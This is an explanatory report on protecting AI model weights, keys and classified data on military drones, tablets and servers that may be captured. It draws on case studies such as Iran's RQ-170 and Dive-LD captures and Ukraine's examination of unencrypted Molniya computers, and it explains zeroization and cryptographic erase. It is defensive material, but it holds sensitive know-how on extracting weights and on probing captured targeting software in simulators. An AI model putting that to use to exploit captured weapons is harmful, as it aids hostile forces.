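# Protecting AI Models and Classified Data on Military Devices That May Be Captured

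## What does a military edge device hold that an enemy would want?

A military edge device is a computer that works at or near the front, often without a network link, such as the processor in a drone, a soldier's tablet or the server in a command post. Armed forces now run artificial intelligence (AI) models on these devices, chiefly to recognise targets, steer drones when the radio fails and sort incoming reports. Some of the devices are captured because they are used close to the fighting. An enemy that captures one may find a working AI model, the codes that let the device join its army's networks, and a record of the people and plans around it. Protecting this information draws on cryptography, chip design, network security and machine learning. How much protection a device needs depends on what it holds.

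A captured device is far more likely to hold a program that distinguishes tanks from trucks than anything like a leading chatbot. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* reports that the US military's AI still consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones with some autonomy still need a good deal of piloting.

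### Weights, keys and secrecy levels

An AI model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, which are the learned numbers those calculations use. Developers set the weights by training, which means running many examples through the model and adjusting the numbers until it gives the right answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to label a new picture "tank". RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security measures, describes the weights as the core intellectual property and operational logic of an AI system. They matter this much because anyone who has the weights file and knows the architecture has the model itself and can run it at will.

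A key is a secret number that encryption uses to scramble data so that nobody without the key can read it. Modern keys are commonly 256 bits long, which allows about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. An attacker therefore looks for the key itself, or for a moment when the data is unscrambled. A device also uses a key to prove to a network that it belongs there, by doing a calculation that only a holder of the right key can do. A lost key can therefore expose stored files, let an outsider into the network, or both.

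The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Controlled unclassified information falls below these levels, but law or policy still protects it. A device normally takes the level of the most sensitive information on it, so a tablet with one Secret map overlay is treated as Secret.

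### Why the model is on the device at all

RAND recommends keeping model weights on secure servers and off local devices. But drones at the front often have to work without a link, so their weights have to be on board. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the older arrangement, in which a drone streams video to a command node dozens of miles away, which runs the algorithms and passes targets to the artillery. Every step needs radio, which both sides in Ukraine jam. The antennas also reveal the command post's location, as happened with the Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka that Ukrainian forces repeatedly struck.

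Delay matters even where the link holds. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, who steer by watching video from the drone, can face a lag of two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 64 kilometres an hour covers about 35 metres in two seconds. Portable Russian jammers also disrupt signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, where the pilot most needs the link. An onboard module that locks on from a kilometre away can steer the last stretch without it. CSIS's interviewees said such modules raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Some of them sell the modules, so the exact figures deserve a little caution, but even half that gain would persuade most armies to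 accept losing some modules to the enemy.

Armies cannot yet run their best AI models on drones. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, explains that the most capable models need outside computing power and so depend on links that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models can run on the drone itself but do less. GovAI expects militaries to use both. Sophisticated autonomy would come first from remote computers and a few large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones would use limited models.

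Memory is a major limit on the size of the AI model a device can run. Nine billion weights at half a byte each take up 4.5 gigabytes, which just about fits on a small drone computer such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which has at most 8 gigabytes of memory. A trillion weights at the same precision would take up 500 gigabytes. Power is the other constraint. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that onboard chips do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than those in data centres, and that stronger chips need batteries too heavy for a small drone.

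Tests on real boards support this. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) ran the same small language model on a Mac and on a drone's computer, where it was roughly 12 to 17 times slower. Three of the four compact models tested for mission decisions never answered a question on the drone's computer. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey of drones that navigate by instructions in ordinary language, found that most methods still run on a ground station.

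Edge devices are becoming able to run more capable models, though. NVIDIA reports that an open model of the Mistral 3 family runs at 52 tokens (word fragments) a second on Jetson Thor, the top of its range for drones and robots. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's frontier models could fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest, which would make a captured drone much more valuable to an enemy. GovAI also notes that leading AI companies may refuse to let their models run in combat zones for fear that someone steals the weights. US forces would then have to choose between weaker American models and Chinese open-weight ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an enemy who captures one on a drone gains only what the military's own further training added to it.

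### A drone, a tablet and a server

In Ukraine, the AI on a drone usually comes as a separate module, often smaller than a bar of soap, made up of a chip with embedded software and sometimes a camera. One maker's module costs $50 to $100. Another, called ZIR, carries a finished model that recognises infantry, cars, trucks, artillery, air defence systems and tanks. Such a model can be as small as YOLOv8 Nano, a freely available object detector with about three million weights that fits in a few megabytes. The drone also carries ordinary software for tracking the target and flying the aircraft, along with an autopilot, which in ZIR's case is the open-source ArduPilot. Any keys on the drone are for its control and data links. Many FPV drones still send analogue video, which is usually unencrypted.

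The amount of mission data on a drone depends heavily on its range. A short-range FPV drone may hold almost none. A Ukrainian long-range strike drone follows a route of more than 1,000 waypoints, laid out to avoid Russian air defences, and compares its camera images with satellite and terrain data that its crew loaded beforehand. Some planning material stays behind because the aircraft does not need it. One operator told CSIS about a 15-to-20-page document that describes the target and the mission minute by minute.

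A drone may also hold a record of what it saw. Scaleout, a developer of edge AI software, describes a design in which a drone runs YOLOv8 Nano on a Jetson Orin Nano and writes every detection to an onboard database, with the object's class, its position in the image, the model's confidence and the time. The drone shares this record with the ground station and other drones when it has a radio link, and stores it when it doesn't. This design makes sense on a battlefield where radio is jammed, but it also means that the drone that has been out of contact longest has the most unsent data on board, and that one captured drone may hold sightings by several others.

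A soldier's tablet is valuable to an enemy mainly for the information it displays, since it usually has little or no AI on it worth stealing. Ukraine's Delta system collects tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day and uses them to give almost every unit commander a digital map of enemy positions and movements on a phone or tablet. Ukrainian soldiers also share sightings in ordinary messaging groups, some of which get thousands of messages a day. A tablet can hold the map, the chats, saved photographs and screenshots of drone video, contact lists, and the passwords or keys that open the army's applications.

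Russian intelligence has already targeted some of this material. The *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes malware that collected device information, data from commercial applications, and data from applications specific to the Ukrainian military from infected Android devices. CISA associates the malware with Sandworm, a hacking group of Russian military intelligence. The malware periodically searched each device and took system and application configuration files, which often show how a device connects to its servers. It did this remotely, and a captor who has the device in hand can look for the same things without hurrying.

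A command-post server gathers the output of many such devices. It has room and power for larger models, perhaps several, including language models that answer questions by searching reports and orders stored on the server. It also holds the software that joins the feeds, archives of drone video, target lists, plans for coming operations, user accounts, and keys for more than one network. One captured server can therefore expose a whole brigade, though an enemy will capture far fewer servers than drones.

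### Where the training data are

A device that runs a model rarely holds the model's training data, because inference does not need the data and it would not fit. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the US firm Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine. At even one gigabyte an hour, that footage would take up 500 terabytes, while a small detector takes up a few megabytes. Ukraine's defence ministry keeps its large military dataset in a protected environment away from the front. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its product's camera and flight altitude, and it trains its model inside that environment without removing the data. The makers of ZIR trained on openly available data, so they had little training data to hide.

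The exceptions arise mostly because combat footage can also be used to train models. A reconnaissance drone that stores video on board therefore holds a small amount of future training data, even though no training happens on it. Some Ukrainian companies also build datasets from their own battlefield operations, so the data is stored, at least temporarily, on equipment near the front.

Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield. In federated training, each device trains on the data it has collected and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. The raw data never cross the network, which protects them well against interception, but they stay on the device and are exposed if it is captured.

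### How fast each item loses its value

Classification levels measure how much harm a disclosure would do. For a captured device, how long the harm stays possible matters just as much, and that period is thousands of times longer for some items than for others.

| Item | What ends its value to the captor | Rough span |
|---|---|---|
| Route or strike plan | The mission is over | Hours |
| Positions on a map | The units move | Hours to days |
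| Radio or network key | The owner replaces it or the network stops accepting it | Until someone reports the loss and acts |
| Model weights | The owner retrains the model | Weeks to months |
| Software flaws | The owner repairs them on every device | Months, sometimes longer |
| Names, fingerprints, informants | Very little | Years |

Several of these items stay useful to an enemy for longer than the table suggests. Once a drone has flown its route, the route can't help an enemy stop that flight, but a path of 1,000 waypoints around air defences also shows where the planners believed the radars were, which stays useful until the radars move. Replacing a radio key protects future traffic, but the old key may still decrypt traffic the enemy has already recorded, unless the radios made a fresh key for each session.

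Model weights go out of date as quickly as the two sides adapt to each other. When a new type of drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors, needs about a week to collect enough sound to train its model, and then updates all the stations remotely. Target-recognition models also need constant updates because each side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. A captor who wants to fool the model therefore has limited time before the next update, but one who wants to copy it has longer, because even a month-old model is useful if it is better than the captor's own. CSIS found that an adversary can replicate drone hardware within weeks, while encrypting the onboard AI software makes that software slower to copy.

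Records that identify people can stay useful to an enemy for years. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, they were in a position to seize American handheld devices for registering fingerprints, faces and irises. A former intelligence officer told PRI (2021) that the large databases sat on a network which the devices' new owners would still have to reach, and that the devices themselves might hold a limited number of records. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, later bought several such devices online and found the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people on one of them. The storage was unencrypted, and a well-documented standard password gave access. That device had last been used in mid-2012, about a decade earlier, but its records could still identify anyone on the list who had worked with US forces.

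### The captor's position

A hacker who attacks over a network is limited to the openings the device offers, and its owners may notice and cut the connection. An enemy who captures the device can take it to a laboratory, where staff can open the case, copy the storage chips, attach probes to the circuit board and work unobserved for months. They can risk ruining one device if they can capture more like it, as they can with cheap drones. Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI-enhanced autonomy. Most missions of low-cost FPV drones fail, and some of the failed drones land largely intact on enemy ground.

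The laboratory's starting point depends on the device's state when it was captured. If the device was off, everything on it is data at rest, meaning data in storage, because ordinary working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes. If that data is well encrypted and the key is kept elsewhere, the captor has only scrambled data.

A device that is running but locked is harder to protect. The captor needs a PIN to use it, but the system has usually unlocked at least part of its storage already, and keys and files remain readable in working memory, as data in use, while the power stays on. If the device is running and unlocked, the captor can open the map and read the chats, and may still have access to the network until someone revokes it.

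Drones do not fit neatly into these categories. In flight, a drone must keep its model decrypted in memory, with no soldier on board to lock it. After a crash, the battery drains or comes loose, and the drone becomes a switched-off device. VGI-9, a targeting system widely used in Ukraine, requires the crew to enter a PIN before each mission, so a captor without the code cannot use the targeting function. The PIN also protects the weights from being copied if it unlocks encrypted storage, but if it only enables a function, the weights may be stored unencrypted.

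A command-post server runs day and night, so an enemy who overruns the post quickly will probably find it running. If the crew has a minute, they can at least cut the power.

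## What have armies learned from captured drones?

Ukrainians routinely take enemy drones apart. *Що бачить російський дрон* ("What a Russian drone sees"), Матюшенко's June 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, describes a hidden workshop where electronic-warfare specialists study the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost without a break, and read out their code. Very little of what such workshops find becomes public, and what does usually comes from a captor who wants to look clever or an owner who wants to play down the loss.

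Outsiders can check claims about captured hardware much more easily than claims about data and software. If an army copies an airframe, outsiders eventually see the copy in flight, at a parade or as wreckage, and can compare it with the original. They can also check a list of parts against photographs. For claims about data and software, they have only the captor's word unless the captor lets them see the files.

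### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011 an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American flying-wing reconnaissance drone, came down in eastern Iran. Iran said its electronic-warfare troops had taken control of the drone and landed it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* describes the RQ-170 as largely intact. Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) reports that President Barack Obama publicly asked Iran to return it, so its ownership was not in dispute.

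Iran soon claimed to have read the drone's memory. In April 2012, to support the claim, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, gave dates for the aircraft's maintenance in California and its transfer to Kandahar in Afghanistan, and said that it had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound two weeks before American forces killed him. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, said he seriously doubted that Iran had read the memory. In February 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial footage that it said came from the drone.

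Dates like Hajizadeh's could have come from a maintenance log on the aircraft or from an informant, or they could have been invented, and the US government had no reason to help outsiders decide which. The footage is somewhat better evidence. If it was genuine, at least part of the drone's storage was either unencrypted or readable by anyone who had the rest of the aircraft. But recovering a reconnaissance drone's old video is very different from recovering its flight software, and Iran never showed publicly that it had recovered the software.

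The evidence that Iran copied the airframe is much stronger. Iran unveiled a lookalike in 2014 and later built smaller drones with the same outline. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace, and Israeli officers said the drone's design was based on the RQ-170. But the outline is the easiest part of an aircraft to copy. Stealth also depends on coatings and on how the engine is buried in the body, and a similar outline doesn't show that Iran mastered either. Iran also didn't gain a valuable AI model, because the RQ-170 came down a year before neural networks became the dominant method of image recognition.

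### The Shahed-136 and its American copy

The United States has also copied an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, which is a cheap one-way attack drone. In its basic form, it flies to coordinates its crew sets before launch. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, describes the American version, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), as "modelled after" the Shahed. When LUCAS drones deployed to the region in December 2025, a US official said the military had obtained a Shahed and reverse-engineered it, working out its design by taking it apart.

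LUCAS is only a loose copy of the Shahed. According to Militarnyi's *LUCAS*, SpektreWorks developed it from its own target drone, the FLM 136. LUCAS costs about $35,000, is about 3 metres long and has a wingspan of 2.4 metres. The FLM 136 has a range of more than 800 kilometres and carries up to 18 kilograms, well under half the usual estimates for the Shahed's warhead. The Americans also added Starlink satellite antennas, which carry live video to an operator and let him pick a new target in flight. A captured Shahed could supply the shape, the proportions and, perhaps most importantly, proof that such a simple drone was worth building, but the satellite links had to come from elsewhere.

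US forces first used the LUCAS drone in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran. By 2 March a video was circulating that appeared to show a nearly intact one in the Iraqi desert. NDTV's *Did US Kamikaze Drone Fail Mission?* describes two men inspecting the drone, and a small truck that might have been able to carry it away. NDTV could not verify the video. Neither NDTV nor Militarnyi reports who ended up with the drone.

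If the video is genuine, Iran would gain little from the airframe, which is derived from an Iranian design. It would be more interested in the satellite terminal, the video link and whatever software connects them to the autopilot. The terminal's usefulness would depend on how soon its operator cut it off. A one-way drone destroys most of its hardware when it completes its mission, but if it fails, the enemy may recover a working computer.

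### The Dive-LD in the Strait of Hormuz

On 8 September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards released pictures of a crane lifting an American underwater drone out of the sea. The drone, a Dive-LD built by the defence company Anduril, is 5.8 metres long and weighs close to three tons. It can dive to 6,000 metres and work largely on its own for about ten days at a time. AsiaOne's *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites a 2024 price of about $2.5 million.

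The two sides disagree about how Iran got the vehicle. The Guards said they captured it in a complex intelligence operation at dawn. Central Command said that it had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, and navy officials told Reuters that it had been "dead in the water". Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* adds that the Guards had announced an attack on an unmanned submarine two days before, but did not connect the two events. Anduril confirmed the loss, and the pictures show the vehicle in one piece. TWZ infers that American forces had completely lost track of it, because they did not destroy it.

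An American official said little about what Iran might learn from the drone, only that it was an older model that "neither collected sensitive data nor carried any classified sonar or ...". That statement covers the sensors and what they recorded, but not the software that steers the vehicle, any keys on board or the maps it navigated by, though these may also be harmless. The model is also "older" only in a relative sense, since the navy took delivery of its first Dive-LD in April 2025.

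It is also hard to say what counts as "sensitive". The same official said that the drone had been surveying regional waters in support of current operations. A picture of the seabed may be unremarkable, but the drone's track shows which stretch the US Navy cared about. TWZ mentions two plausible reasons for such a survey: finding Iranian mines and checking the depth of a shipping route that US forces were keeping open along the coast of Oman. No one has said publicly whether the Dive-LD stored its route in readable form, but if it did, Iran could compare the route with its own minefields.

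Anduril answered that the Dive-LD is "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing it. Palmer Luckey, its founder, wrote that it was built for places where "capture is an expected possibility", and that this one had worked for thousands of hours over several months before Iran took it. This is a fair answer about money, because Anduril has announced a factory that would raise production from 12 vehicles a year to 200, and a navy with hundreds of them can afford to lose one.

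But the price of the vehicle is a poor guide to how sensitive the information in it is. If every Dive-LD runs the same software, a flaw that Iranian engineers find in this one exists in all of them until Anduril fixes it. Anduril also used the Dive-LD as the testbed for Ghost Shark, the much larger underwater drone it developed for Australia, and any code reused in Ghost Shark would have the same weaknesses. Designers who expect capture therefore have to limit the information stored on each vehicle, but Anduril has publicly discussed only the willingness to lose the hardware.

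Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems", and pointed to their record with other American aircraft, but he said that the software has built-in defences. This makes sense, because an engineer can take apart and measure a pump or a pressure seal and usually see what it does, but examining a memory chip doesn't reveal what the encrypted code on it does. Clark was still only saying what he expected as an expert. It would take a statement from Iran's engineers, backed by files, to show whether the defences held.

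Iran's embassy in Ghana taunted in a post that the drone had arrived intact and "still blinking like an idiot". A joke from an embassy in another country is weak evidence of the drone's condition. But if the drone still had power, its main computer may have been running too, and the captors would have had a chance to extract the keys from its memory.

Farzin Nadimi, who studies Iran's armed forces at the Washington Institute, told Reuters that the drone could help the Guards improve their own designs. TWZ notes that Iran could also share it with Russia or China, and China has a large underwater drone programme of its own. The first visible sign that Iran had learned from the drone would probably be a new Iranian submarine with similar parts, as happened with Iranian aircraft after the capture of the RQ-170.

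### The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian investigators gave the fullest public account so far of a captor reading an AI weapon's software. The weapon was the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces the drone to civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level, whose project the state later scaled up.

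In May 2026 Russia began test flights in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front, of a Molniya drone that picks its own targets. On 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board and no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility. Three days later about half a dozen of the drones flew towards a petrol station in the city, none of them transmitting. One failed to get round an apartment building, crashed and exploded, killing three people sheltering there. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, The Insider reports.

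The New York Times published the findings on 24 August, drawing on air-defence commanders, drone experts and the investigators who had examined the wrecks. *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the article, reports that the drones carried cameras and Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer, which costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted. They could open the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and read code that showed which types of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

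The investigators used this evidence to work out how the weapon probably operates. A crew programs the drone to fly to a chosen place, such as a petrol station. The drone steers by the stored images on the way, much as Ukraine's long-range drones do. Near the end, its software searches for a kind of object it has been trained to recognize, most likely a propane tank in this case, and the drone dives at it. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in simulation to target specific objects.

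#### How much of this outsiders could check

Some of the drones had failed to explode and were largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed two of these to the Times reporters, who photographed the Nvidia computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photos that the computers were Jetson Orins. The company said it doesn't sell the boards in Russia and can't track every one that passes through resellers.

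The wreck of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article. The claims about what was on the computers, and about the link between that software and the fatal drone, come from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. Summaries of the article differ slightly on where the computers came from. Meduza places the unencrypted one in the drone that struck the city, while The Insider mentions finds in the wreckage of other drones.

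The account is still credible because it fits the missing antennas, the radio silence and the choice of targets. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), local air-defence officials said that the autonomous tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. But Ukraine has an interest in tighter chip sanctions and in presenting Russia as reckless, so the evidence would be stronger if an independent laboratory had copied the files.

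#### What the code added to the chip

Ukrainian investigators had been finding Jetson computers in Russian weapons for more than a year. DroneXL lists three earlier weapons that contained them: the V2U attack drone, the MS001 variant of the Shahed and the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reports only that the missile's Jetson "may indicate" the use of AI. A Jetson can run a target recogniser, but it can also match terrain for navigation or process video for some other purpose.

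Ukrainian analysts had to infer the V2U's autonomy from its hardware and behaviour. They found no equipment that would let an operator control the aircraft, but they did find enough computing power to run AI software. Observers had also seen V2Us choose targets independently and fly in coordinated groups, apparently by recognising visual markings on one another. CSIS reasonably infers from this evidence that the V2U is a real step towards fully autonomous weapons. In the Molniya, by contrast, investigators could read what the drone was looking for.

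A city that learns from the target list that the drones look for propane tanks can move the tanks, cover them or keep people away from them. The terrain images may reveal the drones' planned approach, which would help defenders decide where to put a gun crew. The officials told the Times, however, that they did not know why Russia had chosen these targets to train on.

These findings will also become outdated. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them. Beskrestnov believes Russia is using the V2U to train its neural network. If so, data from the flights goes into the updates.

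The officials spoke of code and images, but the investigators probably had the captured model's weights too, because on an unencrypted computer these are normally stored in a file close to the code. The investigators have not said what they did with the weights, and the public accounts do not describe Ukraine running the model on test pictures, retraining it or putting it in a drone of its own.

It is also not known why Russia sent the computers out unprotected. The crews may have been testing a new system and wanted its files to be easy to change. The makers may have thought encryption a waste of effort on a cheap drone, which would fit the Molniya's garage origins. Or they may have relied on the warhead to destroy the evidence, though some warheads did not go off.

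### The Russian claim about the Hornet

On 6 December 2026, a Russian drone designer claimed a much deeper success against the Hornet, a one-way attack drone that Ukraine flies. *Inside Ukraine's most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Hornet costs $5,000 and carries 5 kilograms of explosives over 200 kilometres.

Russian reports call the Hornet both Ukrainian and American, and both labels have some basis, since it appears to be an American company's design in Ukrainian service. Lenta.ru's *Владельцем выпускающей БПЛА Hornet для атак на Россию фирмы оказался экс-глава Google* (2026), citing the Russian diplomat Rodion Miroshnik, identifies the maker as Swift Beat, owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Miroshnik is not a neutral source, but Udinmwen also connects Schmidt with the drone. The company has since changed its name to Perennial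 Autonomy, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

Russia had parts of the Hornet drone by the summer. In July Yan Gagin, a member of a Russian foreign-policy council, showed a Hornet warhead to a state television journalist and said that it was the only part made in Ukraine. *Гагин показал боевую часть беспилотника Hornet* (Казаков, 2026) also mentions a soldier from Russia's Rubikon drone centre who had questioned the Hornet's advertised performance. Gagin's display and the soldier's comments suggest that Russian specialists were studying the drone months before the December announcement.

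Dmitry Kuzyakin, general designer of the Russian drone developer Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, told the state news agency TASS that his engineers had opened the "brains" of the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone, using neural-network hacking algorithms and flight simulation (Миронов, 2026, *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*). He said they put the drone into what he called a cybernetic sleep, in which it flew simulated missions and found and destroyed targets, until they fully understood how it worked. According to Kuzyakin, this gave them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army had used.

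A captor with a working flight computer and enough patience could connect it to a simulator, a standard method for testing aircraft electronics. The computer runs on a bench while the simulator feeds it made-up camera pictures and sensor readings. The simulator reads the steering commands that come back, then calculates where the aircraft would now be and what its camera and sensors would pick up next. The computer cannot distinguish the simulation from a real flight. Drone makers routinely run these tests before a first flight.

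A captor can learn a good deal from this method without decrypting anything, provided that the computer starts. Engineers can show it a truck, then a truck under a net, and note when it attacks. They can remove landmarks and see when it gets lost. They learn how the drone behaves in as many situations as they have time to simulate, but they do not obtain the weights. Kuzyakin's remark about libraries implies that his team also read stored files, and that part of his account most needs evidence.

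Kuzyakin offered no evidence in public. The Russian reports include no code, file names or pictures from the simulator, no reply from Ukraine or the maker, and no explanation of how the centre got the drone, whether it was damaged or whether anything on it was encrypted. "Neural-network hacking algorithms" could mean an AI system that helps engineers read machine code, a sensible use of AI, or the phrase could be there only to impress. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) reports that Kuzyakin also called studying foreign technology an important part of work on autonomous Russian drones. He is in that business, so he gains from appearing good at it.

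His earlier remarks make the claim more plausible but less impressive. In October, Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) quoted him denying that the Hornet had any "smart" AI. He said the drone knows its starting point, its direction and the distance to fly, but not its coordinates. When it reaches a road chosen in advance, it turns along it, switches on its recognition system and looks for the types of object listed in its database. This detailed description is useful to anyone who drives supplies along such a road. If it is right, his centre understood the essentials six weeks before the announced breakthrough. A recognition system with a list of object types also sounds very much like an ordinary trained detector.

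The claim is possible, and the simulated flight is the most believable part. Until someone publishes files or a demonstration, we can tell only that Russian engineers are trying to get into the Hornet's computer, not how far they got.

### Copied airframes and missing models

On the day of Kuzyakin's announcement, the Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov predicted that the break-in would let Russia copy American technology, according to Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026). Copying AI models would be unusual, unlike copying airframes, which Iran and the United States have both done. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a captor took a model out of an enemy drone and used it in its own weapon.

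Part of the explanation may be that a copied model is hard to detect. A photograph can show a copied wing but not a copied model, which is a file on a chip. The original owner would have to capture a device carrying the copy, read out the model's weights and compare them with its own. A match would be near-certain proof of copying, because two teams that train separately do not arrive at the same millions of numbers. But the captor could make the match less exact by training the model further. Neither side has much reason to announce what it found, so secret reuse could have happened already.

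Copying a captured model is also probably less tempting than copying an airframe. A target recogniser is trained to find the enemy's equipment, so Russia has little use, at least as a weapon, for a captured model that is good at finding Russian trucks. Some captured software could still be useful, because both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles and a program that steers by terrain works for either side. But a captor can download a good object detector for free and train it on footage from its own drones, and the result will usually suit its cameras and targets better than a captured model would.

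A captor can immediately use knowledge of how the enemy's weapon behaves. Ukraine learned which objects the Molniya was looking for, and Kuzyakin's engineers say that the American developers' mistakes interest them as much as their achievements. A model trained on the captor's own vehicles is well suited to this, since it shows what the enemy's drone can and can't recognise. The Molniya computers don't show how hard it is to get this knowledge from a protected device, because their makers left them unprotected. The Hornet's computer might, if Kuzyakin's centre disclosed what protections it had to break.

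## Can a device be wiped before the enemy reaches it?

The Molniya drones stored code and terrain images unencrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could open them. If the makers had encrypted that storage, each drone could have made all of it unreadable in the last second of flight by destroying one key. Making sure a wipe starts is usually much harder than finishing it in time, because a device about to be captured may have no power or radio link, and its crew may be hurt, in shock or still hoping to save it.

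### What zeroization destroys

Zeroization means deliberately destroying the keys and other secrets in a device so that nobody can recover them. NIST, the US standards agency, sets the requirements for equipment that protects sensitive unclassified data. They are in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3. Equipment for classified data needs separate approval from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

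FIPS 140-3 applies to "sensitive security parameters". According to the security testing company atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), these include both critical and public parameters. Critical parameters are secrets such as keys and passwords. A public parameter, such as the public key a device uses to check its software updates, is not secret, but a captor who could replace it might get the device to accept his own software. In most equipment, zeroization only has to cover parameters stored without protection. If one key is encrypted under another, destroying the encrypting key is enough.

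The standard does not fix an order for a whole drone or tablet, but it makes sense to start with the small secrets that open the most:

1. The device destroys the key to its storage, or the outer key that encrypts it.
2. It destroys the keys that let it read radio traffic and prove its identity to the network.
3. It overwrites whatever is still readable in working memory, such as copies of the keys, the decrypted model weights and the map on the screen.
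4. It reads the key locations back to check that the old values are gone, and signals that it has finished.
5. It shuts down or, if it still has time and power, starts overwriting the stored data.

A crew that still has to report its position should leave the radio's keys until last.

The rules for confirmation depend on the security level. At level 1, the lowest, an operator may erase the secrets by a separate procedure, such as reformatting a drive. From level 2 upward, the equipment must erase them itself and show when it has finished. At level 4, the highest, the erasure must be immediate and impossible to interrupt. Blancco, which sells erasure software, distinguishes verification, which confirms that the operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data is gone. An army can do both on a sample device in a workshop, but it will seldom get even a completion signal from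 a drone that has crashed behind enemy lines. It therefore has to assume that the wipe failed and replace the keys.

### Overwriting, cryptographic erase and physical destruction

Overwriting replaces the stored data with something harmless. A drive that writes 500 megabytes a second needs about 33 minutes to overwrite one terabyte once. Some organisations used to overwrite drives many times, in extreme cases 39, which would take nearly 22 hours at this speed. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* advises against repeated passes because they add very little protection.

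An AI model is much smaller than a full drive. At the same speed, overwriting a 6-megabyte detector takes about a hundredth of a second, and overwriting a 4.5-gigabyte language model takes nine seconds. That would be fast enough for many emergencies. But nearly all drones and tablets use flash memory, where overwriting a file may not remove it. Flash cells wear out with use, so the drive's controller spreads new data across the chip. When software overwrites a file, the controller often writes the new data somewhere else and leaves the old copy in place for a time. The drive also has spare capacity that ordinary software cannot reach. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can address only 900.

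Cryptographic erase avoids most of this problem. The device encrypts everything before storing it, and to wipe the data it destroys only the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so overwriting it at 500 megabytes a second would take 64 billionths of a second, although in practice the command and the memory chip add some delay. NIST puts the whole operation at a fraction of a second, however large the drive.

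The energy saved may matter even more than the time saved. Suppose that erasing a key takes a hundredth of a second at 1 watt, and overwriting a terabyte takes 2,000 seconds at 5 watts. Erasing the key then uses 0.01 joules, which a small capacitor on the circuit board can supply even after the battery has come loose. Overwriting the terabyte uses 10,000 joules, a million times as much, so it requires a working battery.

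Cryptographic erase works only if the device encrypted the data from the start. If a unit turns encryption on after a year of use, unencrypted remnants may still be on the chip. The device also has to destroy every copy of the key, including backups. NIST is wary of encryption done purely in software, because such products often keep their keys in ordinary files. Flash memory can retain old copies of any file, including a key file, and a surviving copy of the key would unlock the whole drive.

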